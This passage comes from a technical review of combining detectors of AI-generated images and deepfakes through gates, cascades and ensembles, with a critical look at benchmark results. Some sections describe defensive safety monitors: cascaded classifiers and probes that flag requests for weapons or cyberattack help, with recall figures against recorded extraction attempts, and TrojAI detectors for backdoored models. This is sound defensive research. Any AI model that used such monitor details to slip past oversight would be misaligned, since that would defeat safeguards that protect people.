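The weak point of this method is the region, the set of similar images on which the program compares the detectors. Suppose the region has ten images and each of two detectors is right on 80% of images of this kind. Each detector has a 38% chance of getting at least nine right and a 32% chance of getting seven or fewer, so the program's choice between them is often due to luck. Using more images makes the estimates steadier, but the additional images are less similar to the new one.

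The program also needs to measure similarity by the features that affect the detectors' errors. If it matches portraits with portraits, but the errors depend on the generator or on compression, the records it compares are almost irrelevant. *META-DES* (2018) concludes that local accuracy alone does not bring results close to a perfect selector's.

### When a gate can help

A gate is a model trained to assign each member a weight based on the input. A system that combines a gate with its members is a mixture of experts. A stacked combiner, by contrast, usually receives only the members' scores.

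Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities that detectors 1 and 2 are right about an input with features x, where x is everything the gate can observe. The best possible gate always picks the detector with the higher probability, so its gain over the better single detector is

E[max(p₁(x), p₂(x))] − max(E[p₁(x)], E[p₂(x)]).

Choosing a detector for each input x gives no gain if one detector is at least as good as any other for every x. A gate can therefore help only if the detector more likely to be right varies between inputs and can be predicted from the input.

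Suppose half of all images are faces and half are landscapes, and half of each kind are fake. In the first case, detector A is right on 95% of faces and 65% of landscapes, while detector B is right on 65% of faces and 95% of landscapes. In the second case, both detectors are right on 80% of faces and 80% of landscapes. In both cases, the two detectors' errors are independent within each kind of image and equally common on fake and genuine images.

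| Method | Detectors specialise | Detectors don't specialise |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector alone | 80% | 80% |
| Best fixed combination of the two verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Gate that recognises faces and landscapes | 95% | 80% |
| Always picking a correct detector if there is one | 98.25% | 96% |

In both cases the detectors often disagree, but only in the first does the content of the picture help to settle the disagreement.

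Running a second detector also takes time and compute. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule switches from detector 1 to detector 2 only when p₂(x) − p₁(x) exceeds c, the penalty for running detector 2 in units of accuracy. The loss from a wrong choice by the gate is the distance between p₂(x) − p₁(x) and c, so mistakes matter little when the two detectors are about equally good after accounting for the penalty.

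### The oracle bound

The last row of the table shows the accuracy of an oracle, a hypothetical selector that always picks a correct member when there is one. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) calls this accuracy the theoretical limit for methods that select a single classifier. The oracle's gain over the best member equals the probability that the best member is wrong while some other member is right. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) proves this identity for language models. If that probability is tiny, a gate that selects one member's output is not worth building. A stacked combiner can exceed the limit because it can flag an image that no member flags at its own threshold.

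A gate should also be compared with the best fixed combiner, which may capture much of the same gain. On Singh and colleagues' 2,000 faces, the best detector and the original combiner were each right on 81 images that the other got wrong, and both were wrong on 25. Each was right on 94.7% of the faces, and an oracle choosing between them would be right on 98.75%. The refitted combiner reached 98.1% without a gate.

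A large oracle gain, however, is weak evidence that a gate would work. If one detector flags every image and another flags none, the oracle is always right, but choosing between them is the original problem of telling fakes from photographs. Whenever two yes-or-no detectors disagree, one of them must be right, so the oracle is right too. Even ten detectors that guess independently at random would give an oracle accuracy of 99.9%.

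On WildAIGC-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 60% of the 600 fakes, while an oracle that picks the best of all 24 detectors for each input would catch all but 8. But the oracle gets credit for every fake FakeVLM catches without any of its many false alarms, because it picks another detector for the real inputs that FakeVLM flags.

*Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026) studies alternative ways of running one language model. It calls a hindsight oracle over many options a "multiple-comparisons trap". On one reasoning benchmark, two thirds of the options that had seemed valid failed when the answer choices were reordered. The paper therefore adds a stricter oracle, which runs every option twice and counts it only if it is right both times. Most image detectors return the same score every time for the same file, so a similar check would need a slightly altered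 copy, such as a new crop.

Real gates usually perform well below the oracle. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 methods for choosing which language model should answer a question. On five benchmarks, many of the methods reached about the same accuracy, far below the oracle's. More training data, larger encoders and full fine-tuning added only 1.24 percentage points on average. The methods mostly learned which models are generally good at which kinds of question, not which model would succeed on a particular hard question. The paper suggests that a gate may need evidence from a first attempt at the question, such as a partial answer or a confidence estimate.

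### OmniAID, a gated image detector

In *OmniAID*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) built an image detector with a gate that responds to a picture's subject. They did so because detectors trained on one subject, such as animals, often do badly on another, such as scenery. OmniAID has one expert each for people, animals, objects, scenes and anime. Guo and colleagues trained a sixth expert to detect traces of generation that don't depend on the subject, using photographs paired with near-identical copies made by passing the photographs through part of an image generator. This artifact expert is always active, and the gate doesn't control it.

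The experts are not complete detectors. Each is a small set of adjustments to the weights of one large pretrained vision network, CLIP. For each picture, the gate picks the two most relevant subject experts, and the program adds their adjustments to the network in proportion to the gate's weights:

final weights = pretrained weights + artifact expert + g₁ × expert 1 + g₂ × expert 2.

The network then runs once with these weights. In one example, the gate gave the "human" expert a weight of 0.94 for a picture of a person. For a picture of an animal with a person, it gave the animal expert 0.69 and the human expert 0.31. Guo and colleagues first trained the experts separately, then froze them and trained the gate, using the correct subject labels. Training everything at once lowered accuracy on GenImage, a standard benchmark, from 95.9% to 86.6%.

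The table gives accuracy on GenImage and two harder collections. Chameleon contains images found online, and the team made Mirage-Test using recent generators tuned for realism. "Old" training images come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 generator, and "new" ones come from a large collection the team built with recent generators.

| Detector | Training images | GenImage | Chameleon | Mirage-Test |
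|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Old | 86.9% | 62.6% | 31.3% |
| Effort | Old | 91.1% | 62.1% | 43.0% |
| OmniAID | Old | 95.9% | 77.4% | 51.1% |
| AIDE | New | 92.5% | 83.6% | 76.8% |
| Effort | New | 85.0% | 82.1% | 81.6% |
| OmniAID | New | 97.2% | 91.4% | 88.4% |

OmniAID was the most accurate detector with either set of training images, but on Mirage-Test the new images improved accuracy far more than the design did. Training on them raised OmniAID's accuracy by 37 points, while its lead over the better of the two other detectors was 7 or 8 points. Even the version trained on the new images detected only 69% of the fake animals in Mirage-Test, compared with 89% of the fake people.

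The gate probably accounts for a small part of the lead. In tests with the old training images, removing the artifact expert lowered accuracy on Chameleon from 77.4% to 66.1%, and letting the gate decide when to use that expert lowered it to 70.2%. Training the gate without subject labels lowered accuracy by 2 points on GenImage and 1.2 on Mirage-Test but raised it by 0.9 on Chameleon. With the new training images, using all five subject experts instead of the best two changed accuracy by about 0.2 points at most. The gate still weighted the five, so none of these tests compared its weights with equal weights.

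The gate slows OmniAID down because it needs its own copy of CLIP to recognise the subject. This is the main reason OmniAID processes 208 images a second, compared with 666 for Effort on the same hardware. AIDE processes 55 images a second.

An image may also belong to none of the five subjects. OmniAID correctly classified 92% of 400 medical images, although its training categories did not include medicine. The gate mostly used the experts for objects and humans, a sensible choice for scans and instruments. Guo and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the gate can handle every unfamiliar subject.

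### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running a cheap detector on every input and an expensive one only on some. If the cheap detector costs c₁ per input, the expensive one costs c₂, and a fraction e of inputs goes on to the expensive one, the average cost per input is c₁ + e × c₂.

In the simplest design, the second detector runs only on inputs the first one flags, and its decision is final. The first detector uses less compute than the second, so the cascade gives the same verdicts as the "all" rule with less compute. Its recall therefore can't exceed the first detector's. A low threshold for the first detector raises that limit. It also produces many false alarms, but each one only requires a run of the second detector.

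*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic developed to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an early version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic to it. By the formula, this cascade uses 43% as much compute as running the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of the cascade's compute. Passing on fewer exchanges would therefore have saved little, and the team looked for a first stage that needed less compute.

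The first detector is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal activations that the chatbot already computes while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also examines the exchange. The final score, on the log-odds scale, is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, so the probe's evidence still counts after escalation.

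The table compares four systems. The team measured the last one on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system scored real conversations without acting on them.

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier system | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
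| One classifier on every exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused fewer than 1% of the escalated exchanges. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% published for the original classifiers. Compared with the earlier system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the cascade of two classifiers refused slightly less than the new system. Some of the savings came from a more efficient second-stage classifier, which by itself cut costs to a third, rather than from the cascade design.

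Recall is harder to measure on real traffic, where harmful requests are rare and unlabelled. Cunningham and colleagues tested detectors on about 7,000 recorded attempts to extract dangerous information, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts got a harmful answer past the probe alone. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked substantially better than using either alone, and better than combining two classifiers. The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than the other classifier's did. The team chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which biases the results upward, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe-classifier pair.

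Other cascades pass on only the inputs with intermediate scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set two thresholds for a probe that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade accepts requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides the rest. Unlike the simpler design, this cascade can flag a request without running the language model.

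The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The probe missed fewer attack requests than Flash inside very long prompts (3% against 6%), but more in conversations that turned malicious over several messages (26% against 14%). Beyond a certain share of requests, consulting Flash more often raised the error again. Kramár and colleagues warn that their margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the reduction in error.

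Passing on uncertain cases is a crude gate because it uses only p₁(x). Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this is enough when the larger model is about equally accurate on all inputs, but not when it is a specialist. In one of their tests, a cascade passed uncertain images from a small general classifier to a larger one trained mainly on dogs. Many of these images were not of dogs, and the larger model was even less accurate on them than the small one. Passing on images that neither model can classify also wastes computation.

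They address this by training a small network that takes the smaller model's outputs and predicts whether the larger model will be right where the smaller one is wrong. This improved the dog cascade, especially when it could pass on only a few images. When the larger model had also been trained on 8% of the other training images, its successes were harder to predict, and the small network overfitted. *SafeRoute* (2025) applies the same idea to harmful requests, with a gate that chooses between a small and a large version of the detector Llama Guard. The two versions had F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.71 (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct). An oracle that called the large version only when it was right and the small one was wrong scored much higher than either while rarely using the large one, but this result has the same weakness as any oracle result.

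### When detectors return no score

A cascade skips some detectors on purpose, but an output can also be missing because a detector failed. The file may be corrupt, the picture may have an unusual shape, or a computer fault may produce a value that isn't a number. Unlike an abstention on an ambiguous picture, such a failure gives information about the software rather than about whether the picture is fake.

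While building QUORUM, Singh and colleagues encountered a serious case of missing outputs. On Apple computers, a fault in PyTorch made all three versions of AIDE return "not a number" for every image, with no error message. The system presented verdicts based on two detectors as if all five scores had contributed, and one document's probability of being AI-generated was 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. After the team fixed this, none of the 2,080 test images produced a missing score, so they made 14 difficult files to induce failures.

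QUORUM handled most of the files correctly. Every detector returned a score for the greyscale pictures, an animated GIF and a very large image. Every detector failed on an empty file, a corrupted one and a text file renamed as a picture, and the system reported an error instead of a verdict. Only some of the detectors failed on the two remaining files.

| Image size in pixels | Missing scores | Remaining scores | QUORUM's probability of AI |
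|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 4 of 5 | 0.019 | 0.9985 |
| 4096 × 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.28 and 0.22 | 0.9991 |

All the remaining scores indicated a real picture, yet the combiner gave a very high probability that it was not real. The system attached a warning that some detectors had failed, but the probability alone would have badly misled a reader.

The cause is how boosted trees treat missing values. If the score that a split tests is missing, the item follows a default direction, which the training algorithm learns from examples with missing scores. QUORUM's combiner was trained without any such examples, so its defaults were never learned, and they happened to lead towards "AI". It returned 0.9995 with all five scores missing, and the single score of 0.019 barely changed that.

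Three scores were missing together because all three versions of AIDE prepare images with the same code. The code selects the two smoothest and two busiest patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and this step fails on such tiny or narrow images. This is the same problem as shared misses, except that the detectors return no score instead of making the same mistake.

### What to put in place of a missing score

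QUORUM's code originally replaced missing scores with 0, which is also the score for a picture that is certainly real, so every failure was treated as strong evidence that the picture was real. Singh and colleagues compared 0 with two other substitutes, a marker for missing data and the detector's average score. They first replaced all five scores, which leaves the combiner with no evidence. Half of the faces were fakes, so a sensible answer would be near 0.5. They then deleted scores at random from the faces, using a combiner trained on complete scores.

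| Substitute | Probability of AI with no real scores | Accuracy, 10% missing | 25% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0006 | 93.3% | 83.9% | 69.7% |
| Missing marker | 0.9995 | 93.8% | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Average score | 0.599 | 96.1% | 92.2% | 83.7% |

Accuracy was 98.1% when no detector outputs were missing. Replacing missing outputs with the average worked best because the average is the least extreme substitute. Using a missing marker was almost as bad as using zero, but it lets the software record that a detector failed.

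The choice of substitute for a missing score hardly matters if the combiner has trained with it. When Singh and colleagues refitted the combiner on data with a quarter of the scores missing, all three methods reached about 96%. But random deletion is easier to handle than real failures, which remove related scores together. A team can also train only on the failures it anticipates, and later failures may differ from those.

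Singh and colleagues therefore prefer a fixed rule outside the combiner. The system gives a verdict only if detectors of at least two distinct designs have returned scores. On the 1 × 1 image, only Nonescape returned a score, so the rule withholds the verdict. The rule must count designs rather than scores because three scores from AIDE would otherwise look like a majority.

On the 4096 × 3 image, Nonescape and Swin both returned scores, so the two-design rule allows a verdict, but the combiner would still have returned 0.9991. To prevent this error, the system must also bypass the combiner whenever scores are missing and average the remaining scores. For this image, the average is 0.25, or "real".

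Two constructed images are enough to check that these rules prevent an absurd result, but not to measure the fallback's accuracy. That accuracy could be low, because Nonescape raises many false alarms and Swin is a weak detector. A team with labelled data could instead fit a separate combiner for every set of detectors that might remain. Three detectors form only four sets of two or more, and logistic regression needs few examples for each.

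## Whether the gains hold on new data

Many of the gains described so far come from tests that favoured the ensemble. Often the combiner had learned from images like those in the test, or the researchers had picked the best combination after seeing the results. A team deciding whether to run several detectors needs to know whether the ensemble still beats a single detector on inputs that were not used to build either.

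### What a fair test needs

An ensemble should be compared with a single detector that the team could have chosen before testing. *LOGER* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) describes an ensemble of five deepfake detectors that came second in a competition. On the 100 validation images, which teams could use during development, the best member was M5, with an AUC of 0.872. On the 1,000 test images, M5 had an AUC of 0.849, M2 had 0.868 and the ensemble had 0.890. The ensemble therefore led M5, the best detector in validation, by 0.041, but led M2, the best single detector on the test images, by only 0.022.

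The larger figure is the better estimate of what the team gained, because nobody knew beforehand that M2 would do best. Picking the best detector afterwards also tends to overstate its performance. If five detectors are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest of their five scores will be about 1.16 standard errors too high on average. Beating that score is therefore a strict test, and an ensemble that falls just short may still be worth running. The team also can't use the holdout data to pick its best combination, because that would inflate the ensemble's score in the same way.

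The split between development and test data matters just as much. Suppose a team takes 32 frames from each video and puts a random 80% of all frames in the training set. Practically every video in the test set will also have frames in the training set, and a detector can do well by recognising the video. All the material from one source should therefore go on the same side of the split. To test an ensemble on new generators, the team has to leave out every image from some generators, both when it trains the members and when it fits the combiner.

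In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues used FaceForensics++, a popular 2019 collection of face manipulations. Its validation videos are so similar to its training videos that every version of their detector quickly reached its best score on them. Those scores didn't show how the detector would do on other collections, so the team built a new validation set from four of them.

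Hopf, Timofte and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* that the competition LOGER entered introduced unfamiliar material in steps. The official training images contained fakes from one face-swapping program, along with blur, noise and compression. The validation images added a second manipulation method, the public test a third and the private test a fourth, and each step also added new kinds of image damage. Teams had 24 hours and a single submission for the public test. The organisers then ran the leading entries on the private test themselves, so no team could adapt to it. All the faces came from the same collection of celebrity videos, so the results are weaker evidence about other footage.

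Finally, both systems should run on the same items, because the comparison then depends only on the items where they differ. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the ensemble alone classifies 40 correctly and the single detector alone classifies 25 correctly. The ensemble is 1.5 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of 0.8 points. If the systems had run on separate sets of 1,000 images, each with an accuracy of around 90%, the standard error would have been 1.3 points. Both calculations assume that images are independent, but a detector's errors tend to be correlated across images from the same generator. Testing on 1,000 fakes from three new generators is therefore closer to running three tests of generalisation than 1,000.

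### TrojAI's nine-round study

The TrojAI programme's final report includes a comparison that meets most of these conditions. The researchers took the stored scores of detectors that teams had submitted in the first nine rounds, from June 2020 to January 2022. In each round, they kept every submission with a cross-entropy loss below 0.44 on the test models, which left 5 to 20 members. They then fitted two combiners. One was LASSO, and the other compressed the members' scores into fewer numbers before applying support vector regression.

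A fair baseline for the ensembles is the detector with the lowest loss on the test models, because the researchers could have picked it without using the holdout models. The table gives the losses of this detector and the ensembles on the test models, then on the holdout models.

| Round and task of the AI models | Members | Best single detector on test | LASSO | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
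| 1, images | 5 | 0.303 / 0.281 | 0.274 / 0.221 | 0.189 / 0.258 |
| 2, images | 12 | 0.324 / 0.389 | 0.267 / 0.716 | 0.266 / 0.414 |
| 3, images | 17 | 0.299 / 0.317 | 0.165 / 0.171 | 0.191 / 0.232 |
| 4, images | 10 | 0.322 / 0.323 | 0.212 / 0.247 | 0.156 / 0.259 |
| 5, sentiment of reviews | 20 | 0.252 / 0.241 | 0.161 / 0.152 | 0.087 / 0.179 |
| 6, sentiment of reviews | 7 | 0.255 / 0.296 | 0.166 / 0.343 | 0.240 / 0.337 |
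| 7, finding names in text | 14 | 0.297 / 0.322 | 0.226 / 0.221 | 0.180 / 0.188 |
| 8, answering questions | 7 | 0.307 / 0.436 | 0.253 / 0.483 | 0.334 / 0.701 |
| 9, mixed text tasks | 13 | 0.326 / 0.391 | 0.330 / 0.487 | 0.304 / 0.605 |

The 0.317 in round 3 is calculated from the average percentage changes the researchers published, because that detector was not among the five best on the holdout models.

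On the holdout models, both ensembles beat the single detector in rounds 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 and lost to it in rounds 2, 6, 8 and 9. Five wins out of nine is no better than chance. LASSO's median holdout loss was 0.247, compared with 0.322 for the single detector, but its average was 0.338, compared with 0.333. LASSO therefore did clearly better in a typical round, but a few bad rounds cancelled the gain in its average. Round 2 was the main cause. Without it, LASSO's average would be 0.291 and the single detector's 0.326. Support vector regression had a median of 0.259 and an average of 0.353.

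Each ensemble also beat the single detector on the test models in eight of the nine rounds, but this is poor evidence that combining helps, because the researchers almost certainly fitted the combiners on those same models. They don't say so outright when describing the method, but they conclude that the ensembles "show promise with training data", which can only refer to the test results. The study that selected small TrojAI ensembles, in the same report, also fitted its forests on the test models.

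### How the researchers measured reliability

The researchers concluded that single detectors were currently more reliable, because their losses changed less between the test and holdout models. The average change was 14% for the best single detector, 51% for LASSO and 60% for support vector regression.

This measure puts the ensembles at a disadvantage because it divides by their test loss, which was artificially low after they were fitted on the test models. In round 5, the support vector ensemble's loss doubled, from 0.087 to 0.179, while the single detector's loss fell slightly, from 0.252 to 0.241. By this measure, the ensemble is far less reliable, although its holdout loss was about a quarter lower. The measure also ignores whether the loss rose or fell. LASSO's loss in round 1 improved from 0.274 to 0.221, which counts as a 19% change. A detector that always outputs 0.5 would count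 as perfectly reliable, since its loss is 0.69 on any set of models.

A better argument for the researchers' conclusion is that the single detector's worst holdout loss in nine rounds was 0.436, while LASSO's was 0.716 and the support vector ensemble's was 0.701. Both ensembles therefore did worse in at least one round than a detector that always answers 0.5. A buyer who checks only a few AI models and can't tolerate such a failure might reasonably prefer the single detector.

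The researchers' results for round 6 contradict their discussion. The best single detector had a holdout loss of 0.296, lower than the two ensembles' losses of 0.343 and 0.337, but the researchers write that both ensembles beat the single detectors on holdout models. A random forest fitted on the same seven members in the selection study had the lowest holdout loss in the round, at 0.203. The members' scores therefore contained enough information to beat the best single detector, but the other two combiners didn't use it.

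### Why the TrojAI ensembles lost four rounds

The researchers suspected that the combiners had overfitted, partly because many members were near-duplicates. A shortage of data could explain the loss in round 2, which had only 12 test models per member. It doesn't explain the losses in rounds 6, 8 and 9, which had 32 to 69 per member, more than any round the ensembles won.

The correlations between members' scores don't separate wins from losses either. On the holdout models, the ensembles lost in round 6, when the average correlation was lowest at 0.68, and won in round 7, when it was 0.84. These correlations are between scores rather than errors, so they are high partly because the members are good at the task.

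The rounds that the ensembles won differ from those they lost in how the single detector did on the holdout models. Its loss changed by between −7% and +8% in the five rounds they won, and rose by between 16% and 42% in the four they lost. In those four rounds, every member with a published loss on both sets did worse on the holdout models, so the single detector was not just unlucky.

One possible reason is that teams had tuned their detectors to the test models through repeated leaderboard submissions. A combiner that learns from scores on those models then gives the members too much weight, for the same reason as one that learns from scores on the members' own training data. The holdout models could also have been harder in those rounds. The published losses fit both explanations.

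A few extreme outputs could also account for much of the increase in loss. Both combiners use regression, so their outputs can fall below 0 or above 1. The researchers limited the members' scores to between 10⁻¹² and 1 − 10⁻¹². If they did the same with the combiners' outputs, a wrong answer at the limit would add a penalty of 27.6. Round 2 had about 144 test models, and in a holdout set of that size, one such error would raise the average loss by 0.19. LASSO's loss in that round rose by 0.45, so two or three extreme errors could explain most of the increase. Calibrating the combined score would have prevented this, and reporting AUC would have shown whether the ensembles also ranked the models badly.

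The comparison also lacks a plain average of the members' scores. An average has no weights to fit, so including one would have helped show whether the problem came from the combiners or the members.

### Deepfake detectors on unfamiliar collections

Wahab, Ugail and Jaleel (2025), in *Ensemble-Based Deepfake Detection using State-of-the-Art Models*, took six published deepfake detectors trained on FaceForensics++ and tested them on two other collections. They also tested two ways of combining the detectors, a plain average and an average that gives more weight to better detectors. The table gives the AUC.

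| Detector | UADFV | Celeb-DF-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| MesoInception | 0.823 | 0.650 |
| Xception | 0.936 | 0.740 |
| CORE | 0.961 | 0.741 |
| FFD | 0.950 | 0.687 |
| SRM | 0.880 | 0.760 |
| UCF | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Plain average | 0.958 | 0.768 |
| Weighted average | 0.958 | 0.769 |

Neither the plain nor the weighted average beat the best single detector on either collection, but the best detector was CORE on UADFV and UCF on Celeb-DF-v2. On each collection, the plain average beat the detector that was best on the other. Its AUC on Celeb-DF-v2 was 0.768, compared with 0.741 for CORE, and its AUC on UADFV was 0.958, compared with 0.920 for UCF. Weighting the average raised its AUC by at most 0.001. These results cover only two collections, and UADFV is small, with 49 real and 49 fake videos in its usual test set.

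Averaging removed a much smaller share of the errors on Celeb-DF-v2, the harder collection, than on UADFV. One minus the AUC is the share of fake-real pairs that a detector ranks in the wrong order. On UADFV, the plain average of scores cut this share by about half, from 8.8% for the average member to 4.2%. On Celeb-DF-v2, it cut the share by about a sixth, from 27.5% to 23.2%. All six detectors learned from the same collection of fakes, so they may well share more errors on fakes that look different from those.

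*Ensemble Deep Learning Approaches for AI-Altered Video Detection* (Khan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines four detectors that examine different evidence. EfficientNet, XceptionNet and MesoNet look for altered faces, and AASIST looks for synthetic speech. The test collection, FakeAVCeleb, contains videos in which the picture, the sound or both are fake. None of the detectors had been trained on it, but the team used half of it as validation data for the ensemble, so the fakes were not entirely new to the combiner.

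| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| XceptionNet, the best single detector | 69.8% |
| Weighted vote | 72.8% |
| Majority vote | 71.2% |
| Stacking | 71.0% |
| Weighted average | 65.8% |
| Plain average | 61.6% |

The best of the five rules beat XceptionNet by 3 points. FakeAVCeleb has only 500 videos in which both picture and sound are real, so a balanced test can have at most 1,000, and 3 points is at most 30 videos. Some of this gain may be luck, because this rule was singled out for scoring highest of the five on the test videos.

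Khan and colleagues suggest that voting did better than averaging because yes-or-no verdicts reduce noise. Another likely reason is that AASIST classed nearly all the soundtracks as real. Its low scores would pull an average below the threshold even when the face detectors were fairly confident of a fake, but in a vote it could add only one wrong verdict. Calibrating the detectors on FakeAVCeleb might have removed much of the difference between the two methods.

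AASIST was 99% accurate on the speech collection it was developed for, but 53% accurate on FakeAVCeleb videos with fake sound and real pictures. The face detectors scored 50% to 52% on these videos, as expected when the faces are real, and the ensemble scored 51%. On videos with fake pictures and real sound, the ensemble scored 77%, compared with 74% for XceptionNet. Including a sound detector did not protect the ensemble against fake sound, because that detector failed on unfamiliar recordings.

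Nobody has yet tested the MIT face-detection ensemble this way, although Zen proposed it partly to handle new kinds of fake. A suitable test would be to fit its random forest on five of the six data sets and evaluate it on the sixth, with each data set held out in turn. If the held-out set contained a new kind of fake, the forest might have no specialist detector suited to it.

### What competitions show

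Ensembles have long done well in deepfake competitions. The winner of Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge in 2020 combined seven networks of one design, EfficientNet-B7, which examined videos frame by frame, according to *ID-Reveal* (2020). *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) reports that most final entries also combined several models, and that the organisers still judged the problem unsolved. But a winning ensemble may have won because of better training data or larger networks, so competition results alone don't measure the gain from combining.

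In LOGER's competition, a single network won. The table gives the AUC of the four leading entries.

| Place and team | Design | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ShallowReal | One network | 0.922 | 0.917 |
| 2, INTSIG (LOGER) | Five detectors, equal weights | 0.890 | 0.882 |
| 3, AntInternational | Two detectors, weighted 35 to 65 | 0.923 | 0.869 |
| 4, HCMUS-Aqua | Three detectors, weighted 1 to 2 to 2 | 0.878 | 0.852 |

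AntInternational's ensemble was narrowly ahead on the public test, but its AUC fell by 0.054 on the private one. Its hand-picked weights may have contributed, but a single network from the seventh-placed team fell even further, from 0.842 to 0.762. A team called PSU combined seven networks chosen for their different kinds of pretraining and still came eleventh, with an AUC of 0.706. The winner had trained its network on images at many resolutions and fine-tuned a newer pretrained backbone, so the gap between its result and PSU's doesn't isolate the effect of combining networks.

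Comparisons within one team are more useful because the training data and methods are more alike. *Robust Deepfake Detection* (Le-Phan, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives such comparisons for the fourth-placed entry. One of its three detectors uses a close crop of the face, another uses the whole image, and the third uses the whole image with additional features from the CLIP network.

| Method | AUC on 100 validation images | AUC on 1,000 public test images |
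|---|---|---|
| Face crop | 0.8805 | 0.8705 |
| Whole image | 0.9303 | 0.8713 |
| With CLIP features | 0.9170 | 0.8669 |
| Ensemble, equal weights | 0.9286 | 0.8764 |
| Ensemble, weights 1 to 2 to 2 | 0.9448 | 0.8775 |

The ensemble should be compared with the whole-image detector, which was the best member on the validation images. The weighted ensemble beat it by 0.0145 on those images and by 0.0062 on the test images. The gain shrank mainly because the weights helped less on the test images, where they added only 0.0011 over equal weights, compared with 0.0162 on the validation images. The weights gave the face-crop detector half as much influence as each of the others. That detector looked much weaker than the whole-image detector on the validation images, but the two were almost equally good on the test images.

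Le-Phan and colleagues also rounded every score to the nearest tenth before averaging. This added 0.0228 to the AUC on the validation images and 0.0002 on the test images. A validation set of 50 real and 50 fake images is too small for deciding details such as rounding.

LOGER kept much more of its gain. Wu and colleagues averaged the log-odds of its five members with equal weights, so there were no weights to overfit. The ensemble led M5 by about 0.05 on the validation images and by 0.041 on the public test. Three members use the whole image, and the other two focus on the most suspicious small patches. On the public test, the first group alone had an AUC of 0.881 and the second had 0.861, while all five together had 0.890. The averaging rule mattered less than including both groups, since averaging probabilities instead of log-odds gave 0.889.

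### A single detector built to generalise

A team could instead build one better detector. Yermakov and colleagues built their detector, GenD, on a large pretrained image network. They trained a simple classifier on the network's output and adjusted only the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network and contain 0.03% of its parameters. Two training penalties pull images of the same class together and spread the whole set out, so that the network makes fuller use of its features.

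The team trained GenD on FaceForensics++ and tested it on 14 other collections. Versions based on three networks had average AUCs of 0.912 to 0.916, compared with 0.884 and 0.885 for two other recent detectors. Four of the 14 collections were not completely new, because GenD's validation set included examples from them, though not the test videos.

Wahab and colleagues' six detectors were also trained on FaceForensics++, so they can be roughly compared with GenD. The CLIP-based version of GenD had an AUC of 0.992 on UADFV and 0.946 on Celeb-DF-v2, while the plain average of the six older detectors had 0.958 and 0.768. Some of the gap comes from how the two teams tested. GenD's figures are for whole videos, with scores averaged over 32 frames. In a comparison of whole videos that Wu and colleagues cite, CORE and UCF have AUCs on Celeb-DF-v2 about 0.07 higher than those Wahab and colleagues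 measured. Subtracting 0.07 would still leave GenD a lead of about 0.11 on Celeb-DF-v2, much more than the ensemble gained over any sensibly chosen member.

Most of GenD's success came from adjusting CLIP's normalisation layers during training. When only the classifier was trained, the average AUC over the 14 collections was 0.760. Adjusting the normalisation layers raised it to 0.903, and adding the two penalties raised it to 0.912. None of the ensembles in this section gained nearly that much from combining detectors.

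The choice of training videos mattered too. Yermakov and colleagues compared 20 training sets that included the original video of every fake with 20 that included none of the originals. Detectors trained on the paired sets had higher AUC on other collections, and those trained on the unpaired sets overfitted sooner. This is probably because a detector can separate unrelated videos by background or lighting, but can separate a fake from its own original only by traces of the manipulation. If every member of an ensemble learns from unpaired videos, they may all pick up the same misleading cues.

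Combining detectors could still improve on GenD, because its three versions have different strengths. The version based on DINOv3 was best on a Korean collection, with an AUC of 0.897, while the other two had about 0.85. On the newest Celeb-DF, the version based on Meta's Perception Encoder had 0.895 and the DINOv3 version had 0.835. Picking the best version for each collection with hindsight would give an average AUC of 0.927, about 0.011 more than the best single version. Averaging all three versions' scores might achieve some of that gain, or even exceed it, without requiring that choice.

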